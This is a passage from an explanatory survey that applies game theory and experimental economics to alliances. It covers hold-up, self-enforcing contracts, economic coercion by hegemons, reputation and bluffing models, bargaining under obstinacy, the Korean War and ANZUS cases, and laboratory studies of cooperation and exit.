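| 0.18 or more | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The initiator never searches in these cases, but its ally pays more as searching gets cheaper because the initiator could look elsewhere. When searching is too expensive to be a threat, the ally pays just enough to make the action worthwhile for the initiator and keeps the whole gain.

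Below a search cost of 1/32, about 0.03, the ally would have to offer more than 0.75 to prevent a search. It instead offers less and lets the initiator search, hoping that nothing better turns up. Sometimes the initiator finds a better partner and acts with the newcomer.

An alliance that makes it somewhat harder to turn elsewhere can be worth joining, even for the country whose freedom it limits. In the example, the initiator gets 0.20 inside an alliance where searching reduces its payoff by 0.08, slightly more than the average of 0.18 it gets from a free search without an ally. This is because it can fall back on the ally's offer if its search goes badly.

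Fang and Ramsay used the model to explain who paid for NATO. In the 1970s, when American relations with the Soviet Union and China eased, the United States had more countries to work with, and its allies' military spending rose while its own NATO spending fell. The old pattern returned by 1980, as relations worsened. Between 1990 and 1998, the other members' military spending fell by 31.4 percent as a share of GDP. Fang and Ramsay think that searching for other partners had become so easy that allies no longer tried to prevent it.

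The decline in allied spending in the 1990s might just reflect a smaller threat from Moscow. They reply that a smaller threat should have reduced allied spending in the 1970s too. That is a fair point, but nobody measured the search cost. In the model, a fall in that cost raises the ally's offer, except that the offer drops when the cost passes 1/32, so the model could fit either a rise or a fall in spending. Total military spending is also a rough measure of what an ally contributes to a joint action.

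### Terms that change only when someone would leave

If two allies renegotiate how to split the gains in every period, the terms change whenever either ally's outside option does. A client that has to plan its budget would prefer steadier terms. Economists have worked out, mostly by studying wages, how steady the terms can be when no court enforces them.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, considered a firm and a worker who can each walk away at any time and trade at the current market wage, which varies at random. The worker dislikes uncertain pay and the firm doesn't mind it, so the firm could profitably insure the worker by offering a fixed wage. But the worker might leave when the market wage was high, and the firm might leave when it was low. Thomas and Worrall found that, in the best contract that neither side ever wants to leave, each market wage has a range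 of contract wages that keeps both sides in. The contract wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back.

Narayana Kocherlakota reached a similar result in 1996 for two people with uncertain incomes who insure each other. If one of them has a good year and would rather leave than share, that person's share rises just enough to make them stay. It then remains at the new level until the other person would otherwise leave.

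This rule gives the patron and client quite different terms from bargaining afresh. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume each side stays in any period when its share is at least as large as its outside option. This understates how steady the terms could be, since each side would also consider the value of later periods.

| Period | Patron's outside option | Client's outside option | Client's share, bargaining afresh | Client's share, smallest change |
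|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 |

In period 2 the client could get 5 elsewhere, so the patron raises the client's share from 4.5 to 5. The client keeps that 5 in period 3, although its alternative is gone. In period 4 the patron finds an alternative worth 6, so it takes back one unit and keeps it.

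The steadier terms depend on both sides expecting that a breach by either one would end the arrangement or badly damage it. In period 3, when *w* is 0, a patron that doubts the client would leave can reopen the deal and push its share back to 3.5.

In a later survey of such models, Thomas and Worrall report considerable empirical support for the version in which only one side has limited commitment. That evidence comes from labour markets, where workers have far more possible employers than small states have possible protectors.

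### Power as the gap between staying and leaving

Hold-up can also shape a whole group of countries at once. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, in the role of the patron. It controls goods or services that others use, such as an international payment system, and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses its demands. A target gives in as long as complying hurts it less than losing access would. The patron's power is therefore the gap between what the target gets with access and without it, which is the target's dependence.

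In the model, governments first set policies for their own firms, for example by subsidising a domestic payment system or restricting the use of the foreign one. The patron then makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand to each foreign firm, and production follows. Since the target can't make a counter-offer, the patron takes the whole gap, whereas Nash's rule would give it half. The target ends up with what it would have had without access, however useful the patron's system is.

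Payment systems improve as more people use them, so a patron can widen the gap between having access and losing it by drawing foreign banks into its own system. This makes access more valuable, and it leaves the banks' domestic systems with fewer users, which makes losing access worse.

A government that expects the patron to take the whole gap cares only about how its firms would do without access. Each payment sent through the patron's system is one that doesn't strengthen the domestic system. In the simplest version of the model, the government's best policy is to subsidise the domestic system and ban the patron's. Every government does this, so the patron loses all its power. The other countries also end up worse off than they would be if the patron couldn't coerce them.

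Clayton and colleagues present this complete separation as an extreme case. In their general model, governments move away from whatever the patron controls, but not necessarily all the way. If a government's policies can't improve how its firms would fare without access, its best policy is to do nothing. This matches the example, in which a client that can't rebuild its forces has no way to protect itself against hold-up.

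### What the patron gains by limiting itself

Clayton and colleagues then let the patron promise to take only a fixed percentage of what its targets earn with access. A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose a country's banks would earn 100 using only a well-developed domestic system. With access to the patron's system they would earn 130, but the neglected domestic system would then be worth only 80 to them. A patron free to take the whole difference between 130 and 80 would take 50 and leave the banks with 80. The country prefers 100, so it bans the patron's system, and the patron gets nothing.

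If the patron can bind itself to take 10 percent, it gets 13 and the country's banks keep 117. The country would accept any rate up to about 23 percent, because above that its banks would keep less than 100.

Clayton and colleagues proved that in their simplest model a small enough percentage always leaves the patron better off than no promise. They suggest that international organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can work in this way. On this view, a powerful country that accepts rules gains power from its reputation for restraint, because other countries keep relying on it.

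They don't explain why the patron would keep its promise. Once the domestic systems have withered, a patron that promised to take 10 percent could demand 30, and the banks would still keep 91, more than the 80 they would earn without access. An organisation can make such a breach visible and give the victims a place to coordinate, but it can't stop a country that is willing to ignore it. The remaining deterrent is the loss of future business, which is weak if the targets would need many years to rebuild. The patron's best percentage may therefore be one that it has no strong temptation to raise, which could be higher than the one it would choose if promises were perfectly binding.

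Clayton and colleagues link the recent surge in economic threats by the United States and China partly to a weaker commitment to the old rules under Presidents Trump and Xi. They note that many countries are now strengthening their protective policies, as the model predicts. This is their interpretation, and they do not test it against other explanations, such as a greater fear of war.

### How much a small alternative is worth

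This model's main idea comes from Hirschman's 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which argued that smaller trading countries should avoid doing too large a share of their trade with any one great power. Hirschman also devised a measure of a country's trade concentration, a modified form of which is now known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Clayton and colleagues, who credit Hirschman, estimated how quickly power grows with a patron's share of supply. If a patron controls a share *s* of what a country buys abroad and withholds it, the price of the country's whole basket of foreign supplies is multiplied by

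(1/(1 − *s*))^(1/(σ − 1)).

Here σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another, and a higher value means that it is easier. They set σ at 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else. Those values imply the following price increases:

| Share of foreign supply withheld | Financial services | Goods and other services |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
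| 80 percent | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 percent | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 99 percent | 370 times | 2.5 times |

The damage to the whole economy is much smaller than these figures suggest, because buyers can turn to domestic suppliers and most countries spend little on finance. But the losses grow disproportionately as the patron's share approaches 100 percent. A patron whose share of a country's foreign financial services falls from 90 to 80 percent loses a great deal of power over that country.

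Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimated that finance is an important source of American power, whereas nearly all Chinese power comes from manufacturing. A coalition of the United States and its main allies, including the euro area, Britain and Japan, supplies more than 80 or 90 percent of many countries' foreign financial services. They concluded that a small or medium-sized country could withstand much of the coalition's pressure if another provider had just 10 percent of the market. That provider would gain much less power than the coalition lost, so the country would not simply be exchanging one patron for another.

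This makes protective policies look much cheaper than full separation. It also gives a patron a strong reason to keep its allies, because American financial threats depend on allied banks and institutions joining in. An ally might supply a tenth of another country's foreign financial services. If the United States broke a deal with that ally and the ally stopped cooperating, American power over the other country could fall by far more than a tenth.

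These estimates depend on values of σ, which are hard to measure, especially for finance. They also measure the harm a patron could threaten, not what it has obtained. A threat of severe harm may still fail if the target doubts that the patron would carry it out.

### When a second patron competes

A rival patron can supply the outside option that a disarmed client lacks. Suppose an alliance between the client and the rival would be worth 8, and the rival would get 3 on its own. The rival could then offer the client up to 5. The client's outside option is 5 again, and under Nash's rule the original patron gets 4 and the client gets 6. If the rival loses interest, the original patron can reopen the deal and get 6.5.

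The original patron can benefit from having this rival. If it has no rival and can't bind itself, the client stays armed and the patron gets 3.25. With a rival, the client can safely disband and the patron gets 4, because competition replaces the promise the patron couldn't make. Once the client has disbanded, however, the patron would gain 2.5 per period if the rival disappeared.

This gives a patron a reason to weaken its rival even at some loss to itself. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model two dominant countries that profit from trading with each other while competing for influence over the rest of the world. Selling to the rival may make it a better alternative for everyone else, so each country may limit what it sells to the other, a policy the paper calls containment.

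A rival may also be unable to bid for every client. *Competitive Alliance Formation* (Delgado-Vega and Pantoja, 2026) models two great powers that each divide a fixed amount of support between two smaller countries in return for concessions. The established power first announces how much support each country will get, depending on that country's policies, and the newcomer responds. If the newcomer had 10 units to give and needed 8 to lure one country away, it would have only 2 left for the other, which the established power could then keep with little support. The established power can design its offer to exploit this risk. A client's bargaining position therefore depends partly on how much support the newcomer would have to give the other client.

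## Theory: what breaking one deal tells the other partners

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that every party knows every other party's payoffs. Under that assumption, a client learns nothing from watching the patron break a neighbour's deal, because it could already work out what the patron would do. Real clients can't be sure whether a patron would give up its bases over an unpaid bill, or how much it cares about keeping its word, so they look at how it has treated others.

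### Reputation as a belief about a hidden type

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, one competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which loses money for both. In theory, every competitor enters and the chain never fights, although common sense suggests fighting the first few to scare off the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain shares the market. A price war in the town before would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town, as it does to cooperation in a game with a known last round.

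Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved this paradox by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain is a "strong" type, which gains from price wars. A "weak" chain, which loses from them, then fights early on, because sharing a market even once would prove that it is weak and bring in every later competitor. In one of their examples, competitors put the chance of a strong chain at one in a thousand and still stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

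Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming a different kind of uncertainty. Their chain always loses money in a price war, but competitors suspect it may be following a fixed rule, such as fighting everyone. They defined a reputation as the beliefs others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its actions. The more often a player can use its reputation, and the more it values the future, the more it will give up to build one. A patron with thirty clients therefore has more reason than a patron with three to make an example of one.

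The doubt can be very slight. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that even if every competitor knows the chain is weak, it might still fight, as long as the competitors aren't sure that the others know.

### Threats and assurances

Unlike the chain store, which has only one thing to prove, a patron that charges for protection must convince its clients both that it will leave them if they refuse to pay and that it will protect them if they pay.

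Suppose the patron asks a client for a single payment of 3, and abandonment would cost the client 10. Write *p* for the chance that the patron abandons the client if it refuses, and *r* for the chance that the patron protects the client if it pays. These are the reputation for walking away and the reputation for keeping promises, expressed as numbers. A client that pays loses 3 for certain and another 10 with probability 1 − *r*. A client that refuses loses 10 with probability *p*. It pays if

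3 + 10(1 − *r*) ≤ 10*p*, or *r* + *p* ≥ 1.3.

A patron that protects everyone has *r* = 1 and *p* = 0, and one that abandons everyone has *r* = 0 and *p* = 1. In both cases *r* + *p* = 1, and clients don't pay because paying doesn't change their chance of protection. The amount by which *r* + *p* exceeds 1 is the extra chance of protection that payment buys. Here it must be at least 0.3, because the client gives up 3 to avoid a loss of 10.

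A more dependent client will pay a less reliable patron. If the client would lose 30 by being abandoned, it pays even when the patron protects only 60 percent of the clients who pay and abandons only 50 percent of those who refuse, because those two rates add up to the required minimum of 1.1.

In these terms, abandoning a client that refused to pay raises *p* and leaves *r* alone, while abandoning one that paid lowers *r*. Suppose the other clients think there is a 90 percent chance that the patron is reliable and protects 95 percent of paying clients, and a 10 percent chance that it is unreliable and protects only half. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the following:

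| What the other clients have seen | *r* | *p* needed for them to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| One paying client abandoned | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Two paying clients abandoned | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Abandoning a paying client may also frighten the others, if they conclude that the patron would certainly leave a client that refused to pay. This fear can make up for the lost trust only up to a point, because *p* can't exceed 1. Once *r* falls below 0.3, no threat will make these clients pay.

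All this assumes that the other clients know whether the abandoned one had paid. The patron will say it hadn't, the client will disagree, and the terms are often secret. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) shows how badly a partial record can damage a reputation. In that model, buyers see what all earlier buyers chose but only the seller's last few actions. Good conduct can then win back trust so slowly that even a very patient seller does no better than in a single encounter. A longer record doesn't rule this out unless buyers can see all of the seller's past actions.

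Clients may also care less about whether the patron was loyal to others than about whether it would be reliable towards them, as the political scientist Iain Henry has argued. Political scientists disagree about how much, if at all, governments judge each other by past conduct.

### How far a bluff can go

Suppose everyone trusts the patron to protect clients that pay, so *r* is 1 and a client pays if *p* is at least 0.3. Clients think there is a 20 percent chance that the patron is a real leaver, which abandons any client that refuses to pay, and an 80 percent chance that it is a bluffer, which would rather keep a client that pays nothing than lose it. With no other clients to impress, a bluffer never leaves, so *p* is 0.2 and the client refuses.

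Now let a second client watch what happens to the first. Write *q* for the chance that a bluffer abandons the first client if it refuses. If the second client sees an abandonment, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the patron is a real leaver at

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*q*).

This is at least 0.3 if 0.2 ≥ 0.06 + 0.24*q*, so *q* can be at most 0.14/0.24 = 7/12. A bluffer can abandon refusing clients up to about 58 percent of the time and still be believed. If bluffers always abandoned refusing clients, the second client would learn nothing about the patron from an abandonment and would still refuse.

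The bluff also works on the first client. If it refuses to pay, its chance of being abandoned is 0.2 + 0.8 × 7/12, or two in three, far above the 0.3 at which it is willing to pay. So it pays, even though it believes four patrons in five would rather keep it for nothing than abandon it.

A bluffer must also be willing to abandon a client. Suppose that doing so costs it 2 in total and that a payment is worth 3. After an abandonment, the second client puts the chance of a real leaver at exactly 0.3, so it does equally well by paying or refusing. In Kreps and Wilson's solution it pays with probability two-thirds, so abandoning the first client gains the bluffer 2 on average, equal to the cost.

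Each further client makes bluffing easier:

| Clients left, including the one deciding | Lowest chance of a real leaver at which it pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent |
| 2 | 9 percent |
| 3 | 2.7 percent |
| 4 | 0.8 percent |

With ten clients left, a probability of about six in a million is enough. But if a patron keeps even one client that refuses to pay, it shows that it was bluffing, and no later client pays. It may therefore abandon a client it would much rather keep. If the reputation works, though, no client refuses and the patron abandons no one. So the abandonments historians can study come disproportionately from cases in which the client misjudged the patron or couldn't pay.

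### What a patient patron can count on

The size of the bluff depends on exactly which types clients think possible. The result in Levine and Fudenberg's *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) depends on this much less. Each player has a fixed course of action to which it would most like to commit itself. If its opponents see any chance at all that it will always act this way, then a patient enough player gets nearly as much as it would if they were certain of it.

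*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky 2024), gives a short proof that the example can illustrate. Suppose that *r* is still 1 and that clients put the chance of a real leaver at only 1 percent. A client refuses only if it thinks its chance of abandonment is below 0.3. If the patron then abandons it, the other clients' belief in a real leaver rises, by Bayes' rule, by a factor of more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Three such abandonments raise the belief from 1 percent to at least 37 percent, and after that nobody refuses. A patron that always abandons refusing clients therefore loses at most three of them, however many it has. It loses 2 on each, so it gives up at most 6 to make all the others pay.

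The result applies less well to promises. Fudenberg and Levine noted that it needs modifying when players move one after the other, because opponents may never see what a player would have done. A patron can show that it carries out threats each time a client refuses, but it can show that it protects paying clients only if somebody pays. If clients start out thinking that *r* is 0.25, nobody pays and the patron never gets to show that it would protect them. A reputation for walking away is therefore probably easier to acquire than one for keeping promises.

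The result also assumes that each opponent plays once and cares only about that encounter. Client states care about their futures, and Wolitzky explains why this weakens the patron's reputation. If a patron treats an armed client well for thirty years, the client will expect good treatment to continue while it stays armed. But it may still suspect that the patron would turn on it once it disbanded its army. Thirty years of good treatment are no evidence against that, so a client that cares about its future stays armed, and the hold-up problem remains.

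The economist Klaus Schmidt identified one exception. If what the patron wants already leaves the client with the worst outcome the patron can force on it, the client has nothing more to fear and might as well go along. In alliances, this favours a patron seeking a reputation for harsh terms over one seeking a reputation for generous ones. Reputation also becomes effective again if accidents occasionally reveal every part of the patron's behaviour, so that clients learn how it reacts to things they would never try on purpose.

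When both sides are equally patient, reputation may not secure cooperation even if they share an interest in it. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas studied a repeated game in which two players get 1 each if both choose a particular one of two actions, and nothing otherwise. Each player has a small chance of being committed to that action. They found equilibria in which two patient players both have average payoffs close to zero.

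A patron can also lose its reputation gradually. If clients see its conduct only imperfectly, it can occasionally break a deal and clients can blame bad luck. Each breach is profitable and does little damage, but Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that such breaches eventually destroy the reputation. A small chance that the patron's type changes from time to time can restore it. Elections may do this for governments, since clients can hope that the next leader will be different, though for the same reason they can't rely on a good one.

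Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, examined what happens if the partners' reactions can end the whole game. Building a reputation is an investment that pays off later, and the game may end before it does. If a patron runs a 30 percent risk of losing its whole alliance system each time it makes an example of someone, it can expect to do so only about three times before the system collapses. Luo showed that reputation can then be worthless even to a player that doesn't discount the future. It regains its full value if persisting is worth the risk of exit and if partners with the same beliefs about the player always act the same way. Real allies need not satisfy the second condition.

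### When every patron is tempted

In these models, the patron profits because clients may mistake it for one that follows a fixed rule and is never tempted to break it. Clients might reasonably doubt that such a patron exists. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) instead assumes that every type of patron gains from breaking a deal and that types differ only in how much. Clients arrive one at a time, know the full record, and decide for a single period whether to rely on the patron.

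The patron in the earlier sections gets 7 from exploiting a client, 4 from honouring the deal and 3 with no client. Suppose clients think it might instead be a steadier patron, which gets 6 from honouring a deal because it values its clients' security for its own sake, or a greedier one, which gets only 3.4 from honouring a deal. As before, a client gets 6 if the patron honours the deal, 1 if the patron breaks it and *w* on its own. The client therefore joins if the chance that the patron will honour the deal is at least (*w* − 1)/5, which is 60 percent for a client with *w* = 4.

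If clients knew they were dealing with the ordinary patron, the patron could average no more than 4. No client joins in a period when it expects a breach, so the patron has to break deals unpredictably. With a long-lived client that cares about its own average payoff, it could break them on a schedule. But if the patron sometimes honours a deal that it could have broken, honouring must be at least as good for it as breaking, and always honouring gives it 4.

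When clients are unsure of its type, the patron can do better. Put its payoffs on a scale where 0 means having no client and 1 means exploiting one. Let θ be what the patron gives up on this scale by honouring the deal, which is 3/4 for the ordinary patron, and let θ₁ be the same figure for the steadiest type, here 1/4. Let γ be the chance of honouring that clients require. Pei proved that a very patient patron's highest average payoff is

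(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁).

For γ = 0.6 this is 0.55 × 0.88 = 0.485, or 4.94 in the original units. Pei also worked out how often each outcome occurs for any type between the steadiest and the greediest:

| Client's outside option (*w*) | Patron honours the deal | Patron breaks it | No client joins | Patron's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 4.50 |
| 4 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 4.94 |
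| 2 | 16% | 63% | 21% | 5.68 |

The worse the clients' alternatives, the more often the patron breaks its word and the more it earns. Clients that join get the equivalent of *w* on average, so the patron takes the whole benefit of the alliance. The most trustworthy type of patron earns no more than the 6 it would get if everybody knew its type. The less trustworthy types profit because clients don't know which type they are dealing with.

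A patron can keep breaking some deals without permanently losing its reputation because even the steadiest type of patron sometimes breaks them, so a breach doesn't prove that the patron is a less steady type. In the equilibria that Pei constructed, the patron's reputation depends on how many deals it has honoured and how many it has broken, falling after a breach and recovering as it honours more deals. When clients are nearly certain that they have the steadiest type, the ordinary patron always breaks the deal.

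These are the best outcomes for the patron, and Pei's model doesn't predict that they will occur, because the same game always has an equilibrium in which no client ever joins. The model does show that a patron can gain over the long run from breaking deals, even when clients know its whole record and are free to stay away, as long as they believe a steadier kind of patron might exist.

### Refusing to give way

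A patron can also use reputation against the client it is bargaining with. Kreps and Wilson considered a chain store and a single competitor, each unsure whether the other is strong. The two play a game of chicken, in which each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, built a theory of bargaining on this idea. Two sides divide a gain, and each has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it never accepts less than a fixed share. Ordinary bargainers pretend to be obstinate. Once both sides have made their demands, each either holds out or concedes, and a side that concedes reveals that it was pretending.

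Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes on the model, gives a formula for how fast each side concedes. Suppose a patron demands 70 percent of the gain and a client demands 50 percent, so that the demands exceed the total by 20 percent. The patron discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The client, which is in more danger, discounts it at 10 percent. Each side must concede at exactly the rate that makes the other willing to keep waiting:

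- Patron: 0.10 × (1 − 0.7)/0.2 = 15 percent a year
- Client: 0.05 × (1 − 0.5)/0.2 = 12.5 percent a year

The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. An ordinary patron would concede faster than an ordinary client, so the patron's refusal is more convincing and the client is the weaker side. To make up for this, the client sometimes gives in at once. If each side has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate, the client gives in at once 32 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, it does so 54 percent of the time, and the probability approaches certainty as obstinacy becomes rarer. When the client doesn't give in at once, half of the disputes last more than two and a half years, and neither side gets any of the gain until the dispute ends.

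Modest demands make a bargainer stronger. If the client had asked for 35 percent, it would have been the stronger side and the patron would have had to give way. Abreu and Gul found that when obstinacy is very rare and many different demands are possible, the shares are inversely proportional to the discount rates, which gives this patron two thirds and the client one third. These are shares of what remains after outside options have been taken into account, so a client in a hurry loses on top of what it loses by having poor alternatives. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation* and found that people do imitate obstinate bargainers.

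### Clients that have to prove themselves

Clients also have reputations. A patron that arms and trains an ally wants to know whether the ally will help when needed, and political scientists have modelled how a prospective ally can convince a patron that it will.

Suppose taking on an ally lowers the patron's payoff by 2, and an ally that later turns up improves the patron's settlement with a rival by 5. The patron forms the alliance only if it thinks the candidate's chance of turning up is above 40 percent. Its initial estimate is 30 percent. Before the patron decides, the candidate has its own dispute with the same rival, which offers to settle.

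Fighting would leave the candidate 3 worse off than accepting the offer, before counting any gains from the alliance. An unreliable candidate would gain only the patron's investment of 2 from the alliance, so it accepts the offer. A reliable candidate would gain another 1.5, for a total of 3.5, because it shares the patron's aims and benefits when the two succeed together. It therefore fights, and the patron sees this and takes it on as an ally. The rival could prevent the war by improving its offer by more than 0.5, but if the alliance is valuable enough to the candidate, the rival may prefer war to any offer the candidate would accept. War can then break out even if the candidate and the rival know everything about each other, because it is caused by the patron's uncertainty about whether the candidate is reliable.

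If the candidate's dispute is instead with one of the patron's existing clients, the candidate shows by making concessions that it shares the patron's aims.

China's part in the Korean War is the main example of fighting to win over a patron. In 1949 Mao Zedong badly wanted Soviet protection and aid, but Stalin doubted that he would stand up to the United States. Mao had twice refused requests from Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, to intervene in Korea. When Stalin agreed in January 1950 to discuss an alliance, Mao sent between 50,000 and 70,000 troops to North Korea that month and later approved Kim's invasion of the South. In October Stalin asked for five or six divisions and Mao sent nine, knowing they would have no Soviet air cover at first. Soviet aid to China then rose sharply.

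American forces were also approaching the Chinese border that October, and the political scientist Thomas Christensen considers their advance the trigger for China's full entry into the war. The advance can't explain what Mao did nine months earlier, in January, so the wish to impress Stalin probably mattered most at the start. But China and the Soviet Union had signed their alliance in February 1950, before the war began, so fighting made an existing ally more generous.

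Australia is the example of a country that conceded. After the Second World War it feared a revived Japan more than it feared communism, while the United States wanted to rebuild Japan as its main partner in Asia. President Truman would agree to a Pacific security pact only with countries that accepted his plans for a peace settlement with Japan. Early in 1951 Australian officials recognised that the pact and the settlement were linked. That September Australia signed a lenient peace treaty with Japan and the ANZUS pact, its alliance with the United States and New Zealand, within days of each other.

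It is hard to tell from this case whether the concession worked as a signal. The United States wanted the lenient treaty for its own sake, so Australia's signature was also a condition of the alliance. American opinion of Australia had also begun to improve before Australia gave way. Robert Menzies's conservative government replaced a Labor one in December 1949, and by March 1950 the American ambassador was reporting that the new government was serious about opposing communism.

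## Laboratory experiments: cheating partners who can or cannot leave

Experimenters can fix what each player gains by cheating, staying or leaving, then change one of these payoffs and watch what people do. The players in the experiments below are mostly students playing for modest sums against partners they can't identify.

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, put players into groups of 12 for at least 25 rounds. In each round, players chose to either cooperate with all their current partners or cheat them all. At the start of a round, some players could drop a partner or propose a link to a new one after seeing that person's last five actions. The record was reliable in some groups, but in others a recorded action might not be the one the player had intended.

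Unreliable records reduced cooperation significantly, while giving players more frequent chances to change partners raised it only slightly. Players were more forgiving when a bad record might just be bad luck. In groups where links could change quickly, they were less likely to drop a partner who seemed to have cheated and more likely to accept one, so cheats kept their cooperative partners. Players with good records also became more likely to cheat, since others could mistake a breach for an accident. A patron benefits from the same doubt when it blames a broken promise on the client's unpaid bills.

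### How much the future matters

No experiment can last forever, so researchers usually end the game at random. A 90 percent chance of another round gives a player the same reason to care about the future as a discount factor of 0.9. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. In their experiment, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent as the chance of another round rose from 10.5 to 89.5 percent. But each subject played only one game under each set of conditions, against a computer.

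Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 later papers, whose 2,415 participants each played several games. They used these data to estimate what experienced players would have done with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs:

| Chance of another round | Cooperate at the start of their first game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
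|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time in both short and long relationships. With practice, they learn to cheat in the short ones and cooperate in the long ones, as the theory predicts.

However, many people cheat even when the theory allows cooperation. At the start of the seventh game, 14 percent of players cooperated where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, and only 49 percent did where it could. Much of the remaining variation depends on how much a player loses by trusting someone who then cheats. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared two treatments with a discount factor of 0.875 and fairly similar temptations to cheat. In one, a player who trusted a cheat lost a third as much as they would have gained from mutual cooperation. In the other, the loss was three and a half times that gain.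 The cooperation rate was 86 percent in the first treatment and about a third in the second.

In the trade example from the first section, free trade can survive if each country has a discount factor of at least 0.25. But suppose a country thinks the other is equally likely to protect its industries from the start or to stay open until someone cheats. It then does better on average by opening its own markets only if its discount factor is at least 5/11, or about 0.45. In the pooled experiments, 56 percent of players cooperated in the seventh game when the payoffs met this stricter condition, against 16 percent when they did not. A client deciding whether to disband its forces is in a similar position, and may refuse a deal that a patient patron would have kept.

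### Letting players walk away

In those games, a cheated player could only cheat back. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, had 291 University of Pittsburgh students play business partners and let some of them leave instead. In each round, a partner could work, at a cost of $1, or shirk. The two shared $5 if their venture succeeded and $2 if it failed. It succeeded 98 percent of the time if both worked, 50 percent if one did and 10 percent if neither did. Each partner saw only the result, so a failure might be due to bad luck rather than shirking. On average, two partners who worked earned $1.47 each, two shirkers earned $1.15 each, and someone working alongside a shirker earned $0.75. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

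When nobody could leave, 48.5 percent of players worked in the first round. When either partner could end the partnership, giving both a fixed payment in each remaining round, 62.6 percent worked. The increase was about as large even when the exit payment was $0.75, which hardly anyone took. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option to leave may simply have prompted people to think ahead.

Players left more often when the exit payment was better than a bad relationship. After working on a venture that failed, experienced players left 4 percent of the time when the exit payment was below a dollar and 27 percent of the time when it was above. A shirker gets a dollar when the venture fails, so a player who stayed and shirked was sure of at least that much. This fits the condition in the patron-client example, where the client leaves for good only if *w* is higher than its payoff under exploitation.

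The size of the exit payment did not affect how often people worked while they were still together. Both partners always had the same exit payment, so neither was more dependent than the other, and the result need not contradict the idea that dependence invites exploitation.

Leaving could also be wasteful: with an exit payment of $1.05, some players left although two shirkers would have averaged $1.15 each by staying. Pairs with exit payments below a dollar obtained about 47 percent of the extra earnings possible from full cooperation, compared with about 24 percent at $1.05. That share then rose by roughly 10 percentage points with each further ten cents. *Better stuck together or free to go* likewise reports that pairs in a joint project earned more when leaving was difficult. Many who left feared that their partner would exploit them or leave first.

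Simulations by Graser and colleagues had found more cooperation when players could leave, but those players moved on to new partners, whereas Wilson and Wu's players received a fixed payment. Experiments that let people choose new partners also found benefits. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts let players in groups of 24 add and drop partners. Cooperation stayed high when players could do so often, because they dropped cheats and sought out cooperators.

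Letting people change partners too quickly can undo this. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) reports that, among 1,529 people in 90 online networks, cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate speed. When links changed slowly, people kept many partners, including cheats. When links changed very quickly, cheats reconnected faster than cooperators could drop them, and the cooperators began to cheat too. States change allies slowly, so keeping bad partners is probably the more relevant problem for alliances.

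### Who loses when a partnership ends

Wilson and Wu also tried exit payments that differed between the partners according to how they had behaved. The table shows how many people worked in their last ten games, counting those whose partnership had ended as not working:

| Payments after a break-up | Working in round 1 | Working in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 each | 57% | 31% |
| $1.25 to the one who leaves, $0.75 to the other | 9% | 1% |
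| $1.25 to the one who leaves, $1.35 to the other | 48% | 29% |
| $1.25 to the more cooperative partner, $0.75 to the other | 89% | 74% |

When leaving first paid better than being left, 89 percent of players left at the first opportunity. Both partners would have done better by staying together and shirking, but neither wanted to be left behind. A client that fears abandonment has a similar reason to leave before anything has happened when another protector would welcome it only if it moved early.

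When experimenters paid slightly more to the partner who was left, players left only 9 percent of the time after a failure and shirked 49 percent of the time, hoping that the other would end the partnership. A patron that wanted to be rid of an ally without taking the blame might likewise neglect its obligations until the client left.

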